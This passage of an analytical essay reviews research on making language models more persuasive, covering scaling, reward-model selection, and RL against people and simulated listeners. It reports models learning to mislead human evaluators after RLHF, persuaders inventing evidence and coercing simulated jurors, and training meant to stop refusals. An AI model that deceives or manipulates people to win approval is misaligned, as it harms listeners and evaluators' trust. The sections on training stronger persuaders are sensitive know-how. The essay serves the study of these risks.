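The ten open models that received only chat tuning are the closest to a model straight from pretraining. But their tuning conversations came from UltraChat, a dataset in which ChatGPT played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT on human ratings, so by imitating it, the open models may have learned some of the clear, confident manner that raters like.

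Among these ten models, the ones with more pretraining were more persuasive. Researchers estimate the amount of computing in pretraining as

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of words it reads. Each tenfold increase in compute went with 1.83 pp more persuasion (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). The largest of the ten, Meta's Llama 3 405B, used about 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest, a half-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. That is 3.7 tenfold steps, so the trend puts the two models about 6.8 pp apart.

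A trend like this is consistent with the idea that models persuade by recalling arguments from their training data, since larger models can recall more of it. But the trend would look the same if larger models were better at inferring what people think and feel.

Among models post-trained by their developers, the trend was 0.32 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute (−1.18 to 1.85), which is too uncertain to be useful. The table shows the four such models in the third study. Outsiders estimated the compute figures because the developers do not publish them.

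| Model | Estimated compute (GPT-4o = 1) | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 release | 1 | 8.62 pp |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 release | 1 | 11.76 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.51 pp |
| Grok-3, from xAI | 12 | 9.05 pp |

In a direct comparison, the newer GPT-4o beat the older one by 3.50 pp. Matching that gain would take about 80 times more compute on the trend for chat-tuned models, or about 160 times more on the flatter trend for all models together (1.59 pp per tenfold increase in compute).

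Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that near-future gains in persuasion are more likely to come from post-training than from scale. The gap between the two releases supports this, but it doesn't measure the effect of persuasion training. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what changed between them, or whether anyone there was considering persuasion. The newer release had its largest lead when the prompt asked for facts, which led it to make more than 25 claims per conversation. So OpenAI may have made it more likely to supply information when asked.

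### Choosing the best of twelve drafts

The team built its reward model by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict the outcome from the exchange so far. At each turn, the model scored every draft reply in the context of that exchange. If a participant had just written that net zero would push up her heating bill, the model might select a draft about insulation over one about floods.

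If the drafts' real effects follow a bell curve, the gain from choosing among them is roughly

gain per reply ≈ ρ × σ × m

Here σ is the spread in the drafts' actual persuasiveness, and ρ is the correlation between that persuasiveness and the reward model's scores. m is how far the best of several random draws typically lies above the average, in units of the spread. It is 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20, so going from 12 to 20 increases the gain by only 15%. Selection works well when the drafts differ a lot and the reward model ranks them accurately.

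The table shows what each method added.

| Method | Models | Added persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating successful conversations (SFT) | Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | 0.26 pp (p = 0.23) |
| Reward model, best of 12 | Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | 2.32 pp (p < 0.001) |
| Reward model, best of 12 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | −0.08 pp (p = 0.86) |
| Reward model, best of 20 | GPT-4o (both releases), GPT-4.5, Grok-3 | 0.80 pp (p < 0.001) |

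The open models gained 2.32 pp, about as much as the chat-tuned trend predicts from 19 times more pretraining compute. The reward model raised Llama 3.1 8B's persuasive effect from about 6 pp to about 9 pp, level with the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, although an 8-billion-parameter model can run on a good laptop. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little money could therefore build strong persuaders outside the developers' safeguards. These people would still need the training data, and 56,283 conversations at nine minutes each take more than 8,000 hours of participants' time.

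For the developers' models, the average gain over both studies was only 0.63 pp. The earlier study's estimate was −0.08 pp, but its p-value implies a confidence interval of about −1.0 to 0.8 pp, so that study could easily have missed a gain of the size found in the next one.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training makes a model's replies more consistent, which leaves the reward model less variation to choose from. In the formula, this means a smaller σ. If the reward model were equally accurate for both kinds of model, drafts from the developers' models would need to vary about a quarter as much in persuasive effect (0.63 / 2.32 = 0.27). An inaccurate reward model is a less likely explanation, because it was trained on conversations with GPT-4o and should have been most accurate on GPT-4o's replies.

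But the open models may also have gained more because they started out worse. A model with only chat tuning sometimes writes a confused or irrelevant reply, and picking the best of 12 drafts almost always filters it out. Part of the 2.32 pp gain may therefore come from avoiding mistakes that a well-trained model doesn't make. Researchers could test this by sending participants a draft with a middling score. If that gave most of the gain, the reward model would mainly be removing bad replies.

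Imitation added surprisingly little persuasiveness, and the p-value implies a gain of at most about 0.7 percentage points. One likely reason is that some conversations succeed because of the participant. Someone who was already wavering may move 40 points whatever the model writes, and a model that imitates that conversation copies replies that had little to do with the result. A reward model is also trained on the failures, so it has a better chance of learning which replies persuade similar people. But imitation raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points, while the reward model lowered it by 2.2.

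This method could probably achieve more than 2.32 pp. All 12 drafts came from the same prompt, so under the storytelling prompt the reward model could only choose among 12 stories and could not pick a fact-based draft instead. The team did this to separate the effect of selection from the effect of the prompt, and they expect selecting across prompts to work better.

### What was the reward model choosing?

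Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gain from training, like the effect of prompts, to models making more claims. But by the arithmetic given earlier, the open models' extra claims predict only about 0.35 pp of their 2.32 pp gain, or 15%. In the third study, the developers' models made 0.32 more claims, which predicts only about 0.10 pp of their 0.80 pp gain.

Even with diminishing returns, the added claims probably do not explain the gain. In the 2026 contests with human persuaders, each doubling of the number of claims seemed to add about 1.5 pp. At that rate, a gain of 2.32 pp requires nearly three times as many claims. Adding 1.15 claims would nearly triple the total only if the models had started with about 0.6 claims per conversation. The average condition had 5.6, and although small open models make fewer than that, they probably make more than 0.6.

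So about 2 pp of the gain seems to come from something other than the number of claims. The reward model could have given higher scores to replies with stronger claims, which wouldn't show up in the count because a striking figure and a dull one each count as one claim. It could also have given higher scores to replies that explained their facts better, or that kept participants in the conversation, which they were free to leave after two turns.

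The reward model may have chosen replies that fitted what the participant had just written. It read the whole exchange, so it could do this without a profile of the participant, and the small gain from adding one doesn't count against this explanation. Researchers could test it by having the reward model score the drafts without seeing the participant's messages. If it still added 2 pp, it would be choosing replies that work on almost anyone.

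### Trained persuaders that met real people

Reinforcement learning can make a model more convincing even when nobody intends it to. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), human evaluators spent 150 hours judging whether a model's answers were correct, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. After the training, their false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct, rose by 24% on reading-comprehension questions and by 18% on programming tasks. The models are old, and convincing someone that a program works is different from changing her mind about net zero. But the study tested people, and it found that a model can become better at winning approval without becoming better at the task.

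The largest test on people comes from advertising. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. They first collected pairs of past Facebook ads with the same image and audience but different wording, and trained a reward model to recognize which version had drawn more clicks per view. Reinforcement learning then changed the writing model itself, by maximizing

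score − β × drift − α × length

where "drift" is how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β and α set the size of each penalty. The drift penalty keeps the model from wandering into odd text that happens to score well. Jiang and colleagues added the length penalty because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long.

For ten weeks in 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model or one that had only learned to imitate good ads. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Advertisers with the outcome-trained model got 6.7% more clicks per view (p = 0.03, which implies an interval from about 0.6% to 13%). The gain is relative, so an ad that would have gotten 200 clicks per 10,000 views gets about 213.

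The comparison shows that training on outcomes can work better than training on imitation, as it did in the British experiments. But more persuasive wording may not explain the whole gain. Advertisers with the outcome-trained model also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which gave Facebook's software more to choose from when it selected the best-performing versions to show. Clicking on an ad is also a much smaller step than changing an opinion, and an ad cannot respond to the person reading it.

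*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* comes closer to politics. In it, 835 Americans each read texts on ten disputed issues, such as whether to add seats to the Supreme Court. The persuader was Llama 3.1 8B after one, two or three stages of training:

- imitation of conspiracy websites, which the researchers used to stop the model from refusing to write persuasive texts
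- imitation of persuasive arguments
- preference optimization, which shows the model two arguments for the same claim and makes the one that had moved its readers further more likely

Training on persuasive arguments raised the average shift in opinion from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimization, the last stage, raised it only to 0.185. Judging from the published figures, the true effect of that stage lies between −0.18 and 0.24 standard deviations, so the study doesn't rule out a useful gain, though it does rule out a large one.

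This seems to reverse the British result, in which imitation added nothing reliable. However, the British models already wrote sensible replies before persuasion training, while a model just trained on conspiracy websites had more room to improve. The preference stage also had little chance to succeed, because it reused the previous stage's dataset and the researchers chose training settings by asking another model whether the output was coherent, not whether it was persuasive. The study was not preregistered, and it found that GPT-4, given a persuasive prompt and a profile of each reader, did no better than a neutral text. That is hard to believe, because a 200-word text by GPT-4o moved people about 7 percentage points in the British experiments.

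Preference optimization also differs from the reinforcement learning that worries people most. It trains the model on a fixed set of old arguments, so the model never gets feedback on new arguments it writes.

### Training against simulated people

A language model needs a great many conversations to learn persuasion from its own attempts, and holding them with people is slow and expensive. Most recent work therefore trains the model against another that plays the listener, and the gains look very large.

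Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. A language model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence. After each of three rounds, a simulated juror rated how likely it was to convict, from 0 to 1, and the model's reward was essentially the rise in that number. A stubborn juror started at 0.10, so the largest possible rise was 0.90. With this juror, 100 steps of reinforcement learning increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion.

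Nothing like this has happened with people. The most persuasive British conversations, which combined every advantage in model, prompt and training, moved participants who had initially disagreed by 26.5 percentage points.

The persuaders improved partly by inventing more evidence, going from about one piece per trial before training to more than six afterwards. They also pressed the juror more directly, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". A human juror would probably ignore that, but simulated participants are sometimes swayed by repetition alone.

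Wei and colleagues then changed the reward to subtract a penalty for each kind of dishonest or coercive move. With the penalty, the persuaders improved by 27% and 26% over their starting points, compared with 76% and 132% in the unrestricted training. The two set-ups also differed in prompts and training length, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the original gain depended on moves that the penalty discouraged.

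The models may not have recognized some of their false claims as false. When the researchers asked the trained models whether their own false claims were true, the models accepted more of them than they had before training. This fits the study of human evaluators, in which models trained on approval also made more convincing errors.

A persuader can learn quite different things from listeners who resist in different ways. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on implicit beliefs, the simulated people had hidden reasons for refusing. Prompted models won full agreement in at most 25.8% of conversations, while a 4-billion-parameter model they trained on the same kind of task reached 52.5%.

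Their method gives the persuader credit during the conversation as well as at the end. After each reply, the software privately asks the simulated person three yes-or-no questions, for example whether the persuader has understood what worries them. It reads off the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no" and averages the three results into a belief score B. The reward for turn t is

(B after turn t − B after turn t − 1) / 2

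and the final decision brings a further reward. Without the turn-by-turn part, the same model reached only 35.8%. Without the reward for the final decision, it reached 19.2%, because it made people more receptive but seldom got them to commit.

The trained persuader asked about the other person's concerns in roughly 80% of its opening messages, and offered concrete plans and asked for a commitment only later. In MindGames, o3 failed to plan its interactions this way when its target volunteered nothing. Nobody had instructed the trained model to ask questions first, so reinforcement learning can evidently teach a small model to gather information before making its case.

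It is less clear whether this would help with real people, because the researchers' rules for the simulated people ensured that asking first would work. The trained model also did well when other language models played the listener, winning full agreement in 75% of conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5, but those listeners followed the same rules. Liu and colleagues accept that it is still unknown whether the results transfer to humans.

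Two other projects also tested their systems only in simulation. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning made a Llama model with 3 billion parameters more persuasive, including to listeners it had not trained with, but it remained less persuasive than much larger models without this training. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, trained a program to choose among 27 strategies for raising donations and then pick a suitable sentence written by a human fundraiser. They report better results when the program also estimates the listener's personality at each turn. But their sample conversation shows that a simulated donor can behave very differently from a real one. When asked how much it would like to give, the donor asks whether $2 would feel comfortable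 and explains how many children that would feed.

In *DiPS*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026) tested their persuader on people as well as in simulation. It plays a fire-service operator who has to get residents to leave before a wildfire arrives. A program trained by reinforcement learning on earlier dialogues picks a style of persuasion at each turn, such as empathetic or directive, and GPT-4o-mini writes the words. In the first simulation, this system was the worst of three methods, persuading 63% of residents, compared with 81% for GPT-4o-mini with only a prompt. When human volunteers played the residents, the trained system persuaded 79%, compared with 74% for the prompted model.

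Those percentages are averages over nine characters, some of whom were played by only two or three people. The trained system succeeded in 44 of 54 conversations and the prompted model in 42 of 54, which is no evidence of a difference. The volunteers were also playing roles, and their own homes were not at risk. Zhang and colleagues later improved their simulated residents, and the trained system then did better in simulation too, by 92% to 88%. But they made those improvements after seeing how the volunteers behaved, so the agreement between the simulated and human results is not an independent check on the simulation.

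## What can untrained performance tell us about gains from reinforcement learning?

No experiment covered so far has used reinforcement learning to train a leading language model on how far people's opinions moved and then tested that model on people. For now, any estimate of RL uplift (what such training would add to a well-prompted model) has to start from how prompted models perform. Three conclusions seem natural, but they conflict.

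| Inference | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling: prompted models already persuade so well that little is left to gain | Training adds little, and least to the strongest models | A trained model beats the same model with the best known prompt by several points |
| Untapped skill: prompted models persuade by supplying information, so training in interaction could add a lot | The trained model fits its questions and answers to the person, and keeps its gain when length and number of claims stay fixed | The gain disappears when length and claims stay fixed, or is just as large when people read replies meant for somebody else |
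| Sharpening: training mostly makes existing behavior more frequent, such as packing in claims | Picking the best of many untrained drafts captures most of the gain | The trained model succeeds with conversations that the untrained one almost never produces |

### How much room is left?

We can't infer a model's score after training from a good score before it. To conclude that training would add little, we must also assume that there is a limit to how far people can be persuaded and that prompted models are already close to it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite influential theories that posit hard psychological limits on persuasion. They also doubt that many people would sit through long, fact-heavy political conversations outside a survey, but that limits how many people a persuader reaches, not how much it changes their views.

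The experiments give little sign that models have hit such a limit. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of participants who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human. About half of the opponents who talked with AI still didn't support the policy. The 3.5 percentage-point gap between the two releases of GPT-4o also shows that strong models have been easy to improve on.

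AI moved people from the same pool several points further than human persuaders did, so the humans had not reached the limit of how far people can move. The small difference between human persuaders in the same group, only about 0.7 pp, therefore doesn't show that the outcome depends mostly on the participant.

The best evidence for a ceiling on persuasion is that selecting replies with a reward model added 2.32 pp to the persuasive effect of the open models but only 0.63 pp to that of the developers' stronger models. But the smaller gain may reflect the limits of the selection method more than a limit on how far people can be persuaded.

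### Would a better listener persuade more?

The untapped-skill inference depends on two claims, that models lack interactive skill and that having it would make them much more persuasive. There is some evidence for the first, chiefly o3's failure when it could not see its target's views, but the evidence for the second is weaker.

Personal information added little in the 2025 experiments, even with a reward model trained to use it. Human persuaders didn't gain much from listening either. In the 2026 experiments, they said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts in 71% of conversations, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. Persuaders chose and described their own approach, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of listening. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite a large study of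 video conversations in which high-quality, non-judgmental listening didn't increase persuasion.

MindGames suggests otherwise, because o3 did far better when it knew what people valued. But in Moore and colleagues' game, the same fact can win over one person and put off another. That is probably less common with a policy such as net zero, where most arguments in favor will sway nearly everyone at least a little. Training in interaction should therefore add more in negotiations, or with conspiracy beliefs, than the average over British policy questions would suggest.

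Newer models probably also have the skill. With only a prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked questions first and proposed plans later, much like the small persuader that Liu and colleagues trained, yet it won full agreement about half as often. So asking questions first cannot fully explain the trained model's success. Before training, the small model also asked questions early, but it offered far fewer concrete plans.

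### New abilities or sharper ones?

A central dispute since 2025 has been whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only sharpens existing ones. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics and programming, where software can check each answer.

Researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, to measure whether a model can already solve a problem before training. A model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts on average has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of about 96%. If training raises its pass@1 to 90%, the model has become much more reliable at a problem it could already solve.

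*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the models they started from. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives an example. A small mathematics model got 29 school problems wrong before training and right afterwards, but the untrained model also solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In a separate run, though, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the paper treats as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

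*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides the best counterexample. On one family of programming puzzles, a model solved nothing in 128 attempts per puzzle, then solved them all after reinforcement learning in stages. Failing 128 times doesn't prove that success was impossible, since a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success per attempt would fail all 128 attempts at a single puzzle 88% of the time. But such a model would be very unlikely to fail on every puzzle in a large set.

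*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It argues that training strengthens simple skills a model already has until it can chain them into solutions it never produced before. Suppose a task needs five steps and the model gets each right 20% of the time, so it completes the task once in 3,125 attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, it succeeds 59% of the time. This looks like a new ability, although the model could already do each step some of the time.

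In the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), about two thirds of the mathematics and programming studies mainly emphasized better single attempts, while about one third reported success on a wider range of problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) treats the question as still open and describes evidence that models mainly learn when to use reasoning habits they already have, and that a short opening cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from training. The older model o1-preview behaved similarly in MindGames, where it won far more often once it had to choose explicitly between asking and telling.

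### How far do the results from mathematics carry over?

Pass@k measures whether a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. It has no real equivalent in persuasion because a model can't have k first conversations with the same person. Only the single attempt counts, so sharpening alone, which makes a model more likely to give the best responses it can already produce, could make it much more persuasive.

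The rewards also differ. A model that never solves a problem gets no signal about how to improve, while a model trained to persuade gets partial credit, because even a mediocre conversation may move someone 5 points. Training could therefore improve it gradually from wherever it starts. But opinion change is a very noisy measure of how well a model argued, whereas software can check a sum instantly and without error.

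The most obvious way reinforcement learning could make a model more persuasive is by training it to make more claims, but a good prompt already produces most of that gain. In the 2026 experiments, AI with an information prompt made about 37 claims per conversation, and each doubling of the number of claims seemed to add about 1.5 pp. Doubling again to 74 claims would, at the same density, require messages of nearly 600 words, which participants might not read. For a well-prompted model, a large gain would therefore have to come from better claims, better explanations or a better fit to the person.

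Some of the "better" claims could be false. In those experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. A reward based only on opinion change would therefore do little to discourage a model from making up claims.

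### Why the best of twelve drafts is only a first step

The training gains that Hackenburg and colleagues measured came mainly from best-of-k selection, with k = 12 or 20. Their reward model learned from conversations in which GPT-4o played the persuader, so its score for a reply is roughly

Q(conversation so far, reply) = expected outcome if the persuader sends this reply and then carries on as GPT-4o normally would

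Choosing the reply with the highest Q is one step of policy improvement in reinforcement learning. It can undervalue replies that help only if the persuader also changes its later replies.

Suppose that opening with facts about net zero produces a 9-point gain. Opening by asking the participant what worries her produces 8 points if the model then argues as usual, but 12 if it builds the rest of the conversation on her answer. The reward model scores the facts at 9 and the question at 8, so best-of-k selects the facts. Reinforcement learning could first improve how the model uses such answers, then train it to open with the question once that produces the larger gain. To do the same with best-of-k, a developer would have to collect new conversations with the improved persuader, retrain the reward model and repeat.

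Selection also limits how far a model can move from its original behavior. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the replies the model now sends. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that for best-of-k selection

KL ≤ log k − (k − 1)/k

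For k = 12, this is 2.48 − 0.92, or about 1.6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) per turn. For k = 20, it is about 2.0 nats. No individual reply can become more than k times as likely as before.

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula gives an upper limit on the distance, though earlier papers had treated it as exact. If a model has two equally likely replies, the distance never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large k is. For long messages the formula is nearly exact, because the model almost never writes the same text twice. But the distance reflects differences in wording as well as in substance. Choosing among twelve drafts that make the same point in different words can produce the full 1.6 nats without making the model more persuasive.

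Over seven turns the limits add up to about 11 nats, so selection can change a whole conversation a great deal. The tighter restriction is that a good reply has to appear among the drafts. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains, the chance of finding a rare output depends on how often the original model produces it and how many drafts it writes. If a particular question appears in 1% of drafts, the chance of seeing it among 12 is

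1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

A plan that needs three such moves in a row would occur in only about one conversation in 700, even if the reward model gave each move a high score.

Reinforcement learning can make those moves common because it changes the model that writes the drafts, but this also creates a risk that best-of-k doesn't have. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that best-of-k always samples from the original model, while reinforcement learning samples from one that keeps changing, and it is unclear whether that model will keep producing good but rare responses. For example, a model that learns early to list statistics might stop asking questions before it has learned how to use the answers.

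Beirami and colleagues cite experiments in which best-of-k did better than reinforcement learning with a drift penalty at the same KL distance from the original model. The measured gains are therefore reasonable estimates of what one round of selection can do, but they are not upper limits on what training on whole conversations could achieve.

### Opinion change is a noisy, slow and expensive reward

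People's final opinions vary for many reasons besides the persuader. In the 2025 experiments, the 95% interval for the information prompt's advantage over the basic prompt was 1.84 to 2.75 percentage points. If the 91,000 persuasive conversations were split evenly among the eight prompts, the width of that interval implies a σ of 17 to 18 points, where σ is the spread in final scores that starting scores don't explain.

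With σ = 18, the earlier sample-size formula gives the number of conversations each persuader needs to reveal a 1 pp difference:

n ≈ 16 × (18 / 1)² ≈ 5,000

Participants in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour, and their policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. With the same pay and conversation length, comparing two persuaders would cost about £28,000 in participant pay. Detecting a difference of 0.5 pp would cost four times as much.

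Reinforcement learning does not need a significant result at every step, because errors partly cancel out over many small updates. But it still has to separate the persuader's contribution from the noise. A spread of 0.7 percentage points between persuaders, against a residual spread of 18 points, accounts for only 0.15% of the variance (0.7² / 18²). A single successful conversation is therefore very weak evidence that the persuader did anything well.

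The same calculation makes the coaching experiment less informative about a ceiling. The debaters could see how far each conversation had moved someone, but they had only about 20 conversations each. If a debater told stories in ten and cited facts in the other ten, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 8 points. Almost any real difference between the strategies would be too small to detect with that much noise, so the debaters could hardly have learned what works from the scores alone.

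Training for lasting change would be harder still. AI's average effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. Detecting a 10% improvement in the immediate effect takes about 3,100 conversations per persuader. Detecting a 10% improvement in the remaining effect would take about 144,000 per persuader if the noise stays the same, and the results would arrive about ten months later.

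A reward model solves part of the problem because it can learn from old conversations and then score new replies instantly. But training against it also rewards replies that it overrates. Best-of-12 can pick an overrated reply only if one appears among 12 ordinary drafts, while reinforcement learning can teach a model to produce such replies all the time. A developer would need to keep checking the results with real people.

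Companies with popular chatbots may have a cheaper source of data, since hundreds of millions of people talk to these systems every week. They could measure clicks or purchases, as Meta did with advertisements, though they would rarely know what users believed before and after a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues have transcripts labeled with opinion change, but they say the UK AI Security Institute does not allow them to share most of these, partly because others could use them to train persuasion models.

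### Can simulated people replace real ones?

Simulated participants solve the cost problem and make training more efficient. Liu and colleagues ran four conversations with the same simulated person from the same starting point, then reinforced the model's replies in the conversations that went better than average. Real people can't start over, so each comparison would need different people, and the differences between them would add noise.

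Training a model on simulated people may reward the wrong things. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models and people agreed only slightly on which arguments were persuasive, with a kappa of 0.08 to 0.18 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). New content and assertive language had more influence on people, while the models gave more weight to formatting and signs of credibility and less to emotional appeals. A model trained to persuade simulated people might therefore learn to add headings and name experts when new information would be more persuasive to real people.

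The choice of simulation can change which persuader looks best. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, the persuader that only repeated its claim competed with five leading models. It ranked second with plain simulated people, first when their prompt described related beliefs, and last with the structured simulation. The researchers warn that training on an unfaithful simulation can favor the wrong strategies.

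Success against several simulated listeners is not much better evidence that a model will persuade people, because the simulations may share the same faults. The small persuader in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* also improved against models from Mistral and Alibaba, so it had learned more than the quirks of one listener, but every listener was a language model.

Even within a simulation, one measure of persuasion can fall while another stays the same. When Liu and colleagues doubled the weight on their turn-by-turn reward, the simulated listeners ended up just as receptive, but the share who fully agreed fell from 52.5% to 30%.

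Testing whether simulated gains carry over to people would be much cheaper than training on people. Detecting a gain of 3 percentage points would take about 600 human conversations with each version of the model, while detecting a gain of 10 points would take only about 50. Many of the gains reported in simulation are so large that a small human trial would probably detect even a fraction of them.
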